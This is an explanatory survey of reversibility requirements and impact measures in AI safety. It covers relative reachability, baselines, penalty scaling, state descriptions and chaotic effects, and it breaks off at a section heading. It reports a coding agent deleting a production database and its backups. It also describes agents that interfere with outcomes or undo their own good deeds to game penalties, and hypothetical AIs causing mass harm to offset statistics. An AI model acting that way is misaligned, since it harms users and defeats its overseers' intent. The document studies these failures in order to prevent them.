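# Value-neutral and value-weighted measures of irreversible loss in AI safety

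## Reversibility as a safety requirement for AI

A reversibility requirement is a rule that an AI system should not destroy options that nobody can recover. Most safety rules need a description of harm, which is hard to write. This rule seems simpler because it tests for permanence instead, but it also needs a measure of loss, since nearly everything an AI system does closes off some option. Researchers disagree about whether such a measure can work without information about what people value.

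The idea grew out of the problem of side effects, which are changes to the world that a task does not require. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) illustrate the problem with two examples in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. In one, a robot has to get from point A to point B as fast as it can, and a vase stands on the shortest path. If the robot follows only its instructions, it will break the vase, because they reward speed and don't mention vases. In the other, the robot has to make an omelette, so it breaks eggs. Both breakages are permanent, but the robot could avoid the vase by taking slightly longer, whereas it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. A sensible rule should therefore prevent the first breakage and allow the second, which it cannot do on the basis of permanence alone.

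Developers already use informal versions of the rule. In its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI asks its assistant to take extra care with actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. In April 2026, a coding agent misread a routine task and deleted the production database of the rental software firm PocketOS, along with all the backups, in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

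What it takes to undo something is less obvious than it looks, even in software. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions of tool-using agents into five classes of reversibility and set three conditions for exact restoration:

- a complete record of the earlier state exists;
- whoever is acting already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's help;
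- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An email fails the last condition even if the sender deletes it quickly. The draft registry puts 115 of its 536 tools in the most severe class. When one of its two authors reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, partly because of different assumptions about who might have been watching and who could carry out the recovery. Applying the label "irreversible" therefore takes some judgement. Harm can also occur even when an action is successfully undone. Restoring a saved copy of a file can erase a colleague's later edits, and an action can hurt people before someone remedies it.

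### States, policies and reachability

Researchers express the vase and omelette examples in a form a machine can compute by using a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of choices. Each state in the model is a complete description of the world at one moment, in the model's vocabulary, such as "robot at A, vase whole" or "robot at B, vase broken". In each state the agent picks an action. A transition function gives the probability of every possible next state, which depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent got there (this is what "Markov" refers to). A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and a discount factor makes reward count for less the later it arrives. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Krakovna and colleagues also assume a "noop" action, which has the same effect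 as switching the agent off for one step.

Reachability is a number for how well the agent can get from one state to another if it tries as hard as it can. For states x and y,

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

Here N is the number of steps from x to y under a given policy, γ is a discount factor with 0 < γ ≤ 1, and E is the average over any randomness. If the agent never reaches y, N is infinite and, for γ below 1, γ^N is 0. The maximum is over all available policies, so the measure depends on what the agent could do, not on what it intends to do.

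Suppose the robot can glue the vase back together in ten steps and γ is 0.99. The reachability of the whole-vase state is then 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 0.90. If the glue holds only half the time and the robot gets one attempt, reachability drops to about 0.45. If the vase is beyond repair, it is 0. A computer can find these values by working backwards from the target state y, where the value is 1. At any other state, the value is γ times the expected value of the next state under the best action.

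In the undiscounted case (γ = 1), time no longer matters, and R(x; y) is the highest probability, over all policies, of ever getting from x to y. A vase that the robot can certainly mend scores 1, the same as a vase it never touched. Undiscounted reachability therefore registers only permanent loss, while discounted reachability also registers changes that take the agent time to reverse.

An option is a state, a set of states, or a goal that the agent can still reach from the current state. An action is irreversible if it makes some previously reachable state permanently unreachable.

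### Baselines

An impact measure quantifies how much an action changes the world, or the options available in it, relative to a comparison state called the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues show that a seemingly harmless choice of baseline can make an agent behave badly.

The obvious baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began, but it works only if nothing except the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and the agent has to cross the room, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. Once the customer eats, no policy can bring the sushi back. An agent penalized for every departure from the starting state therefore has a reason to prevent the meal. Under two of the three measures tested, the agent took the sushi off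 the belt, which the researchers call interference.

Comparing the world with what would have happened had the agent done nothing removes that incentive, since the customer eats in both versions, but it creates another. In a different simulation, a vase on a conveyor belt will smash when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the do-nothing world, so rescuing it counts as a deviation. Under several of the penalties, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting. *Low impact*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes a version in which an AI cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the annual death statistics where they would have been.

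Krakovna and colleagues favour a third baseline, stepwise inaction, which is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is then penalised for each change only once, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by reversing a good deed later. Because damage may be delayed (a vase placed on a belt breaks some steps afterwards), the comparison has to run both versions of the world forward. This method performed well in both simulations, but it depends on "doing nothing" being a harmless default. For an agent driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, and compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty. Krakovna made the broader point in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP that toy environments usually have a well-defined null action and the real world does not.

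### Penalties and constraints

A designer who has an impact measure can put it to work in two ways. One is to subtract it from the reward. At each step the agent receives

reward − β × impact

where β sets how heavily impact counts. The simplest impact measure is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state, and in its undiscounted form a fully irreversible change scores 1. Say that each step costs the robot 1 point, that the detour round the vase takes two extra steps, and that an omelette is worth 50 points. With β at 10, walking through the vase saves 2 points and costs 10, so the robot goes round. Breaking the eggs costs 10 and earns 50, so it cooks. The penalty has told the vase from the eggs without any information about either, purely by way of how much the task needs each breakage.

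The agent makes the omelette without breaking the vase only when β is between 2 and 50. At lower values it breaks the vase, and at higher values it doesn't make the omelette. In their simulations, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept whichever did best on a score that represented the designer's true preferences and was hidden from the agent. That is fair for a test, but outside a simulation the designer usually has no such score. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed setting with one that adjusts while the system runs, which gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

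The other way is a hard constraint, which forbids certain actions whatever the reward. A constraint needs a protected set of options that must remain reachable. Krakovna and colleagues think constraints work well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid, but are too rigid as a general rule, because an agent that may never make its starting state unreachable cannot break eggs to make an omelette. A penalty can instead be too weak. If the impact score has a ceiling, as reachability scores do, a large enough reward will outweigh the penalty for any loss.

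### Why researchers wanted a rule without a list

Constraints suit a research programme that aims to prove AI systems safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, ideally a proof, but otherwise a bound on the probability of failure. The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If the model has up to a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers 1,000 steps supports only about 37% confidence in the real world (0.999 to the thousandth power).

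*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this approach among its priorities, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds a programme on the mathematics and software it needs. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis as of May 2026, gives one example of a specification that sets an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to a do-nothing counterfactual. This counterfactual is an inaction baseline.

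That example leaves "harmful" undefined, and defining it is the hard part. Engineers routinely write specifications for avoiding collisions or keeping a machine within a safe region. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that it is harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world and people dispute the edge cases. Automatic translation from ordinary language into formal specifications has not solved this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that the resulting formulas are mostly grammatical but often fail to capture the intended meaning, so a proof built on them may give false assurance.

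A general rule against irreversible loss seemed to remove the need to list every harmful effect. Krakovna and colleagues wanted to avoid penalising each possible disruption separately, because that takes a lot of human input and is unlikely to scale to complex environments. Arbital adds that a list of forbidden effects protects only what its writers thought of. A powerful AI asked to paint every car pink might use self-replicating nanomachines that keep replicating after the cars are painted. Few people would have listed that effect, but a general rule against large effects would cover it. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna described work on side effects as "minimalistic value alignment", in which the system may not do exactly what people want but at least avoids catastrophe.

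Dalrymple and colleagues discuss two related shortcuts. One uses conditions strict enough to guarantee safety on their own, and the other uses conditions that only make a system safer. Reversibility seems to be the second kind, because an action can do a lot of harm before anyone undoes it.

The hope depends on a distinction that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, draws in Arbital's *Value-laden*. A category is value-laden if an agent cannot apply it reliably without a lot of complicated information about human goals. Suppose an AI has to cure cancer without important side effects. One cure raises the patient's level of thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%, which probably matters little. Another raises serotonin by 5% and noticeably alters the patient's emotional state, which matters a good deal. An AI with a perfect grasp of biochemistry could predict both changes but could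 not tell which is important, because importance depends on what people care about. "Any side effect" may be a much simpler category than "important side effect", just as a library of every possible book takes less information to describe than a library with one particular book in it. The simpler category includes many effects that nobody minds, and Yudkowsky suggests minimising side effects of every kind and checking the remaining ones with a human operator.

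A measure of irreversible loss can be a neutral count, which gives every lost option the same weight, or a weighted count, which weights each lost option by its importance to people. A neutral count includes a broken egg as a loss and may rank it above a real harm. A weighted count can rank losses correctly, but only with the information about human values that researchers hoped a reversibility rule could do without.

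## Counting every lost state equally

The simplest neutral measure, which kept the robot away from the vase, is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues call it unreachability. Without discounting or chance, it is 0 if the agent can restore the baseline and 1 if it can't. Because the score can't exceed 1, an agent that breaks a hundred vases at once receives the same penalty as an agent that breaks one.

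The ceiling causes the most trouble when the task requires something irreversible. A cooking robot that has broken its eggs can never return the kitchen to its starting state. It has already incurred the full penalty, and smashing the plates adds nothing to it. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, calls this the "what the hell effect". Daniel Filan's *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* includes a version in which a robot that has already knocked over one of two vases should still walk round the other instead of deciding to "fail with abandon". The stepwise baseline removes part of the problem, because each new breakage then adds another penalty of 1. It doesn't help the agent choose between two single actions that cause very different amounts of loss.

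Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) had already built such a choice into the Box environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. A gridworld is a board of cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time. In this one, a box blocks the way to the goal, and the agent can push it but not pull it. On the shorter route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good. On the longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can then push it back. Leike and colleagues wanted the agent to take the longer route. Their scoring, which the agent cannot see, subtracts 5 points for a box left against a continuous wall and 10 for a box left in a corner.

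Unreachability gives both routes a score of 1, because an agent that pushes the box to the right and back again ends up on the other side of the box and can never recreate the original arrangement of box and agent. The agent therefore takes the shorter route. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna granted that one could call this an artefact of a toy world, but thought it pointed to something important, that irreversibility comes in degrees. A box that can still slide along a wall has lost less freedom of movement than a box that is stuck.

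### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues proposed a remedy, relative reachability, which extends the comparison from the baseline state to every state in the model:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

The sum runs over every state s, and |S| is the number of states. R(baseline; s) is how well the agent could have reached s from the baseline, and R(current; s) is how well it can reach s from its current state. The difference is the reachability lost through the agent's behaviour. The "max" turns any negative difference into 0, so a state that has become easier to reach contributes nothing to the sum. Dividing by |S| gives an average between 0 and 1. Without discounting or chance, every R is either 0 or 1, so the result is the number of states that the agent could have reached but now can't, divided by the total number of states.

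The formula handles each state separately so that new options cannot offset destroyed ones. Krakovna and colleagues contrast it with empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. If an agent replaced the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, its empowerment could stay the same, and a penalty on lost empowerment would then not apply to the destruction.

The factor 1/|S| makes this a neutral count because it gives every state the same weight. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of such measures, shows that relative reachability is one of a family of measures in which a designer chooses a set of things to compare, a weight for each and a way of summarising the differences. Equal weights are therefore a choice, and Krakovna and colleagues mention that a designer could instead give each state its own weight.

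They illustrate the count with a world of two vases, which has four states: both whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. Breaking the first vase makes two of the four unreachable (both whole, and only the second broken), so it scores 2/4, or 0.5. With discounting, the score is (1 + γ)/4, which is slightly lower because one of the lost states was already a step away. If the agent then breaks the second vase, it can reach only one of the four states, and the total loss rises to 0.75. Unreachability would have been 1 after either break.

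The score now depends on how much the agent destroys, though each further loss adds less. Each broken vase halves the number of reachable states, so the first adds 1/2 to the score, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and the tenth less than 0.001. The robot from the earlier example loses 2 points whenever it makes a detour. With β set at 10, it would lose 5 points for breaking the first vase and 2.5 for the second, so it goes round both. But if it had already broken two vases, it would lose only 1.25 points for a third, and would walk straight through it. This is the "what the hell effect" again, starting later. A larger β delays the effect further but doesn't remove it, because in a long enough row the penalty for the next vase eventually falls below the penalty for a detour. Filan reports that every method he knew of passed the test with two vases, but a longer row would be a harder test.

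### The gridworld experiment

Krakovna and colleagues tested these measures in 2018 and 2019 on agents that learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for every action in every state and updates it from experience. Each agent played 10,000 rounds. Its share of random moves fell steadily from 100% to zero over the first 9,000, and it relied on what it had learned for the last 1,000. In the Box environment, the agent earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each move. The researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds and rescaled them so that 1 represents the safe, longer route and 0 represents a box in the corner.

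An agent with no penalty scored 0, as did an agent with the unreachability penalty under any of the three baselines. An agent with relative reachability scored close to 1 under all three.

This is good evidence that relative reachability fixes the fault its designers had in mind, but much weaker evidence about whether it can rank different kinds of harm. The Box environment contains a single movable object, and the position Leike and colleagues penalized most heavily is also the one that closes off the most states. An agent that only counts lost states therefore does as well there as one that takes account of what people want.

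The exact calculation also takes far too much computation outside toy worlds, because it must determine whether every state can be reached from every other. A world of 20 states has 400 pairs of states. Add ten yes-or-no features and it has 20,480 states and about 419 million pairs. The researchers had each agent estimate reachability from the moves it had made, assumed that nothing in the environment happened by chance, and supplied a perfect simulator to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggested using a set of representative states instead, which would reduce the computation, but somebody would have to decide which states are representative. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) still described impact measures as limited to fairly simple settings such as gridworlds, partly because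 they require the agent to observe the state it is in.

Researchers on language-model agents now mostly cite relative reachability as a precedent. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions it alongside a different line of work, in which agents use the typical order of events to learn which actions they cannot reverse. Waghmare and Sufi also cite it, but they sort tool calls into classes instead of counting lost states. A call's most severe effect determines its class, so emailing one outsider and emailing a thousand both fall in the top class. Like unreachability, their scheme is insensitive to size, and they leave severity to a separate assessment.

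### An egg and a patient record

A slightly richer example has losses of different kinds. Suppose a hospital robot works in a kitchen and has access to the ward's computer, and its model of the world has two features. One is an egg, which is either whole and in one of nine positions, or broken. The other is a patient's record, which is either stored or deleted, with no backup. The egg has ten possible values and the record has two, which makes 20 states. The egg starts whole and the record starts stored. The robot can move the egg to any of the nine positions, break it, or delete the record, so it can reach all 20 states.

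| Action | States still reachable | States lost | Relative reachability score | Unreachability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the egg | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete the record | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Break the egg | 2 | 18 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Do both | 1 | 19 | 0.95 | 1 |

Without discounting, breaking the egg removes the 18 states in which the egg is whole, nine positions with the record stored and nine with it deleted. Deleting the record removes the ten states in which the record is stored, one for each of the egg's nine positions and one for the broken egg. Breaking the egg therefore counts as the greater loss, by nearly two to one.

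The score also depends on the order of events. Once the egg is broken, only two states remain, and deleting the record removes one of them. The deletion then scores 1/20, or 0.05, a tenth of what it scored while the egg was whole, even though nothing about the patient has changed.

### Why the egg outranks the record

The ranking follows from a general rule about independent features. Features are independent if the agent can set them in any combination, and if a change to one has no effect on what the agent can do with the others. Suppose a feature has m values, all within reach, and an action leaves only k of them reachable. Then the share of states lost is

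1 − k/m

The other features cancel out if all their values are still reachable, because each one multiplies the number of lost states and the total number of states by the same factor. The rule gives 1 − 1/10 for the egg and 1 − 1/2 for the record, and it has no term for importance.

When an action leaves a feature stuck at a single value, k is 1 and the score depends on m alone. A yes-or-no feature then scores 0.5, whatever it represents, and any stuck feature with three or more values scores higher. If a model records a patient only as alive or dead, the patient's death scores 0.5, the same as breaking an egg recorded only as whole or broken. A trolley jammed in one of 50 possible places scores 0.98. The person who writes the model chooses how many values each feature can take.

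In a detailed model of the real world, the features with the most possible values tend to be ones nobody cares about. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* expects heat dissipation, convection currents and the positions of air molecules to dominate any measure that ignores human values. Counting every lost state equally also misses any harm that closes off no future options, as Krakovna acknowledged in 2018.

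A defender of the neutral count can reply that important things are seldom independent of everything else. Hospitals, for example, keep patient records because they use them. Suppose the model also has a feature for treatment, with ten values (untreated, or on one of nine medicines), and the robot cannot give any medicine without the record. The model now has 200 states, and deleting the record before treatment starts leaves only 10 of them within reach. That loss scores 0.95, while breaking the egg still scores 0.9, so the count now ranks the two losses correctly without weights.

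This reply is partly right, since a thing that people rely on for many purposes will often make many states reachable. But the ranking is correct only if the modeller includes enough medicines. With three medicines instead of nine, deleting the record scores 0.875 and the egg ranks first again, even though the patient needs the record just as much.

### Necessary losses and trivial losses

People who complain that a neutral count penalises broken eggs may mean that a cook has to break eggs, so a rule against it makes the robot useless. Or they may mean that a broken egg hardly matters, so it should not score higher than a deleted patient record.

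A designer can deal with necessary losses by scaling the penalty against the task reward, as in the omelette example. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes the usual way of choosing the scale, which is to start with a heavy penalty and lower it until the agent does something useful. If the steps are too large, the designer can jump from a setting where the agent does nothing to one where it behaves unsafely.

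Scaling the penalty also works only if the reward function includes the benefit that justifies the loss. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, tested relative reachability in several gridworlds. It kept the agent from breaking a vase and from stepping on a toy train. In another gridworld, the owner wants the agent to keep the train running, which requires permanently using up a battery. When the task reward included a running train, the agent did what the owner wanted only if the penalty was small. When the reward covered only reaching a door, the agent failed, because the penalty counted the used battery as a loss and the reward included nothing to offset it.

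Trivial losses are a different problem, which no value of β solves because β multiplies every loss alike. The penalty for breaking the egg is 1.8 times the penalty for deleting the record, whether β is 1 or 1,000. Suppose the robot could gain 20 points by deleting the record to free up disk space. To prevent that, the designer has to set β above 40. The penalty for breaking an egg is then more than 36 points, so the robot won't cook a breakfast worth 30. If the designer lowers β enough for the robot to cook the breakfast, the robot will also delete the record. And if the robot can do a job equally well by breaking the egg or by deleting the record, it will delete the record at any value of β for which it does the job.

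Lindner and colleagues make the same point with a chemical plant. An AI system runs the plant and earns reward in proportion to how much it produces. Different reactions can make the product, each with its own mix of waste. The system is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, compared with a plant that isn't operating. This penalty is based on kilograms rather than states, but it is neutral in the same sense, because a kilogram of oxygen counts as much as a kilogram of poison. The system therefore has an incentive to find the reaction that makes the most product for the least waste, even if that waste is mostly toxic.

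Suppose two reactions earn 100 points each, but one releases 1 kilogram of toxic waste and the other releases 3 kilograms of harmless oxygen. If the penalty is λ points per kilogram (λ corresponds to β), the toxic reaction scores 100 − λ and the oxygen reaction scores 100 − 3λ. The toxic reaction therefore scores higher at every λ above 0. Once λ passes 100, both scores are negative and the system shuts the plant down.

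## What counts as the same state

The egg scored higher than the patient's record because the egg had ten possible values in the model and the record had two. Another modeller could describe the same kitchen and computer differently, and the same actions would then get different scores under the neutral count.

Suppose the modeller tracks only whether the egg is whole or broken. The model then has four states, and both actions score 0.5. Or suppose the modeller keeps the nine egg positions but gives the record 99 possible contents, any of which the robot can type in, plus "deleted". The model then has 1,000 states, and only ten of them are reachable after the record is deleted. Deleting the record therefore scores 0.99, more than breaking the egg.

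| Values for the egg | Values for the record | States | Score for breaking the egg | Score for deleting the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 positions, broken | stored, deleted | 20 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| whole, broken | stored, deleted | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 positions, broken | 99 contents, deleted | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| none (egg left out) | stored, deleted | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The 1,000-state description ranks the two losses correctly, but for a bad reason. At most one of the 99 contents is true of this patient, so when the robot deletes the record, it loses almost only the ability to write false content. Overwriting the true content with false content scores 0, because the robot could type the true content back.

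Extra detail can also lower a score. Suppose 81 of the egg's 90 values in the model are different ways for it to lie broken on the floor, and the robot can push the mess from any of these to any other. Breaking the egg then leaves 81 of the 90 values within reach, so it scores only 0.1. By choosing where to draw fine distinctions, a modeller can give breaking the egg almost any score between 0 and 1.

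### Continuous quantities

A real egg can sit at any point on a shelf, so there are infinitely many states in which it is whole. Breaking the egg and deleting the record each remove infinitely many states, and dividing either loss by the total number of states, which is also infinite, gives no answer. Calculating either loss requires first dividing the shelf into a finite number of sections or choosing a way to measure it.

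If the shelf is divided into sections, all positions within a section count as one state. On a 90-centimetre shelf, 10-centimetre sections give the nine positions of the original example and a score of 0.9 for breaking the egg. The score is 0.67 with 45-centimetre sections and 0.99 with 1-centimetre sections. In a footnote to *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) mention that continuous variables will need "a sensible binning", but they do not say what would make a binning sensible.

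The alternative is a measure in the mathematical sense, a rule that gives every set of states a size, as length does for stretches of shelf. This avoids dividing the states into sections, but it requires choosing which quantity to measure. Suppose a machine can cut cubes with edges of up to 2 metres, and damage reduces that limit to 1 metre. The machine has lost half of its options measured by edge length, but seven eighths measured by volume, because the largest cube it can cut has shrunk from 8 cubic metres to 1.

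Continuous quantities cause trouble for reachability too, since an agent will almost never restore one exactly. Krakovna and colleagues therefore give a more general definition that credits the agent for getting close. In the undiscounted case it is

R(x; s) = max over policies of lim E[e^(−δ)]

where δ is the distance between the agent's state at time t and the target state s, and the limit is taken as t grows without end. At a distance of 0 the agent gets full credit. If the closest it can get and stay is a distance of 0.1, it gets about 0.90, and at an infinite distance it gets nothing. The ordinary definition is the special case in which identical states are at distance 0 and all others are infinitely far apart. The designer has to supply δ, and with it a judgement about which differences are small.

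### The bucket of water

Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, shows how much depends on that judgement. A robot has to reach a destination on the far side of a shallow pool, and a bucket of water stands at the near edge. The balance of salts in the bucket differs slightly from that in the pool. The fastest route is to run straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool on the way. Whether the robot can undo this depends on what the water is for:

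- If it is just a bucket of water, only the rough quantity matters. The robot can dip the bucket back into the pool and draw out the right amount, so the kick is perfectly reversible.
- If someone has balanced the salts for an industrial purpose, the robot has to recreate the exact mixture, which is possible but takes a lot of difficult work.
- If it is the water from the last bath that somebody's husband took before he died, only the same molecules will do, and the kick is completely irreversible.

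Suppose that refilling the bucket takes two steps and rebalancing the salts takes 100. With γ at 0.99, the discounted reachability of the original state after the kick is 0.98 for the ordinary water, 0.37 for the industrial water and 0 for the bath water. The robot, the kick and the pool are the same in all three cases, so the values differ only because different later buckets count as the same bucket.

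Armstrong argues that the robot can't always go round the bucket and has to be able to kick some buckets, because a robot that avoided everything that could be a large irreversible loss by somebody's standards couldn't do anything at all. One commenter on the post said that people manage this with rules of thumb, such as that nobody leaves something precious in a cheap-looking container, unattended and in the way. Those rules probably work quite well, but they are information about how people treat the things they value.

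If a designer describes states as finely as possible to avoid missing any difference, down to the level of molecules, nearly every action is irreversible. In an earlier post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong considers a plant growing in a back garden. If it had been a different species, it would have affected the particles around it differently, and within eight minutes the atoms in the sun would be in different positions. Even thinking of the wrong name for the plant would change their positions.

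In a description that fine, moving the egg, breaking it and deleting the record all cut the robot off from practically every state it could otherwise have reached. They receive practically the same score, so the penalty no longer affects which of them the robot chooses. Arbital adds that an AI could seem safe in training and become unsafe afterwards. During training, it may have a crude model in which most actions leave most of the world unchanged, and the penalty works as intended. If it later learns enough physics to see that everything it does affects every particle in its future, all its actions receive the maximum penalty.

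### Descriptions that do not consult values

The finest description of a state is useless for this purpose, so a value-neutral count needs a coarser one. The count stays neutral only if the designer can choose that description without considering what people care about.

Armstrong and Levinstein propose sorting possible worlds into cells according to a long list of variables, and treating all the worlds in a cell as the same. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest change in the probability of any cell:

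R = max over cells of |P(cell, if the AI is on) − P(cell, if the AI is off)|

The list can include things nobody cares about, such as Io. Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions of variables, in the hope that an AI cannot gain great power without disturbing at least one of them. The variables can be loosely defined. For example, the stock exchange's closing numbers could be defined as whatever signal arrives on a particular wire. But the designer has to leave out anything the AI changes merely by running, such as its own electricity consumption.

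This measure seems reasonable as a tripwire for an AI that is taking over the world, and it uses very little information about values. It is much less useful for comparing ordinary losses. Deleting one patient's record won't noticeably change the air pressure in Dhaka, so the deletion scores about 0. A designer can add the record to the list, but only by deciding that it belongs there. Armstrong conceded in the earlier post that such a list may group together worlds that people find very different, or separate worlds they consider virtually identical.

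A designer could instead compare states only by their large physical objects, such as animals, mountains and planets. *Low impact agency* recounts an objection to this. Suppose an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. Physical size is therefore a poor criterion for choosing features, even though it is value-free.

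A more promising idea comes from physics, which distinguishes a microstate, which specifies every particle, from a macrostate, which specifies only a few overall quantities such as temperature and pressure. Two glasses of water at the same temperature are in the same macrostate even though their molecules are arranged differently. Donald Hobson, commenting on Armstrong's post, suggested choosing features by how well they predict the near future. For a box of sand being shaken, the total mass and average speed of the grains are good features, while a scrambled code computed from one atom's position is a bad one because it contains information but helps predict almost nothing. Hobson would give the robot an hour to act and an hour to undo its action. An action counts as reversible if the robot could use the second hour to bring all the good features close to where they would have been had it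 done nothing.

Armstrong objected that people's ideas of "similar enough" don't match the physicist's. Someone who needs any liquid would accept purple-tinted alcohol in the bucket, even though it is a different macrostate, but someone who has kept a husband's bath water would accept no substitute, even one in the same macrostate. Hobson answered that people tend to treat a difference as important when it has large consequences later. If slightly wrong salt levels will make a nuclear reactor explode, then radiation in the atmosphere is a highly predictive feature, and the robot will leave that bucket alone without knowing anything about human preferences.

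Hobson's answer handles the industrial water but not the bath water. If the robot refills the bucket and nobody finds out, there may be no later consequence to detect, but the loss is still real to the person who kept the water. An event's effect on predictions also depends more on its physical scale than on its importance. For example, a burst dam affects more of the near future than the death of one patient upstream. Hobson called the proposal a rough sketch and would not have been surprised if no version of it worked.

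Another option is to let the AI form its own description. An AI with limited memory has to compress the information it stores, so it will keep averages and discard most details about molecules. Armstrong describes this as a kind of implicit coarse-graining. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna suggested taking features from an agent that people have trained on everyday tasks. To do its work, a household assistant would learn to represent objects such as vases, and perhaps to tell green ones from red ones. Krakovna had not tried to build this and was unsure how practical it would be.

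The suggestion is sensible engineering, but the features would come from tasks that people chose. Krakovna's criterion was that the description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing differences in the human reward function, so it explicitly depends on human values. Lindner and colleagues add that an advanced system may do better by changing its own features, in which case the designer would no longer control how fine they are. Limiting what the system can perceive would keep the features coarse, but the system could then miss a poisonous gas that people can't detect either.

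A more ambitious response is to demand a measure that gives the same score under every description. Alex Turner, who developed a measure based on goals instead of states, once listed this among the properties an impact measure should have, along with independence from human values. An agent that represents the world differently but does the same things should calculate roughly the same impact. Relative reachability fails this test because it gives the broken egg three different scores across the four descriptions of the kitchen.

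According to Arbital, meeting the demand might take a language that can express any possible model of the universe, with a natural distance between outcomes in each model, so that the same rule would work whether the AI thought in terms of atoms, quarks or chess moves. Nobody has such a language, and Arbital predicts trouble even with one. Turner withdrew the list in 2020. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* gives Turner's later view that talk of side effects already assumes a goal, which makes some effects "side" effects, and an ontology (a way of dividing the world into things), which separates one effect from another.

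### Weather and hurricanes

Coarse features work best when small differences stay small. In a chaotic system, these differences grow until they appear in any description that includes the system, however coarse. If a robot opens an oven door in March, the weather in many places will differ by the following year in rainfall and wind speed as well as in the positions of molecules. Lindner and colleagues point out that coarser features therefore don't remove the problem.

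If ordinary cooking already changes the weather as much as any action can, a hurricane that the robot causes on purpose adds nothing to the penalty. A measure that ignores the weather would not penalize the hurricane either.

Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this problem by comparing forecasts instead of outcomes. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter chooses Alice over Bob, partly because breakfast was apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein don't think the breakfast should count as having a high impact, because many minor events could have swung the election.

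The same method separates the two kinds of hurricane. Suppose a city has a 2% chance of being hit this month. The robot's cooking will affect the weather, but the robot can't tell how, so its forecast is 2% whether or not it cooks, and the difference is 0. If it tries to steer a hurricane into the city and expects a 90% chance of success, its forecast rises to 90% and the difference is 88 percentage points. The method works only if the robot estimates each probability separately and then subtracts. If it instead estimated how much the two worlds would differ, it would always get a large number, because it knows that some hurricane will take a different path. Lindner and colleagues thought the approach promising, but in 2021 they knew of no impact measure that implemented it.

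A drawback of forecasting is that the penalty depends on what the AI knows. Arbital raises the question of whether an AI could then release poison into the environment so long as it didn't know who would be hurt. Suppose the poison will kill 1,000 people at random in a city of a million. If a measure tracks each resident's chance of survival separately, none changes by more than 0.1%, and the near-certain catastrophe shows up only if the measure also includes the total number of deaths. Forecasting therefore solves the hurricane problem only if the description already contains the right variables.

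Better forecasting also makes more effects foreseeable, but only up to a point. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that weather can be predicted only about ten days ahead and that no amount of intelligence could overcome chaos. People can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, so an agent could still cause a storm on purpose within that limit.

Penalizing chaotic effects also has dangers. A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* expected the AI to deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its butterfly effects and keep the world on its predicted path. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna found it problematic either to penalize butterfly effects or to ignore them, since an agent that is not penalized for them may learn to act through them. Krakovna suggested that more interpretable agents might help, because an agent would have to explain why it served apricots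 to someone who wanted biscuits, but did not know whether this would work.

### The weights inside a description

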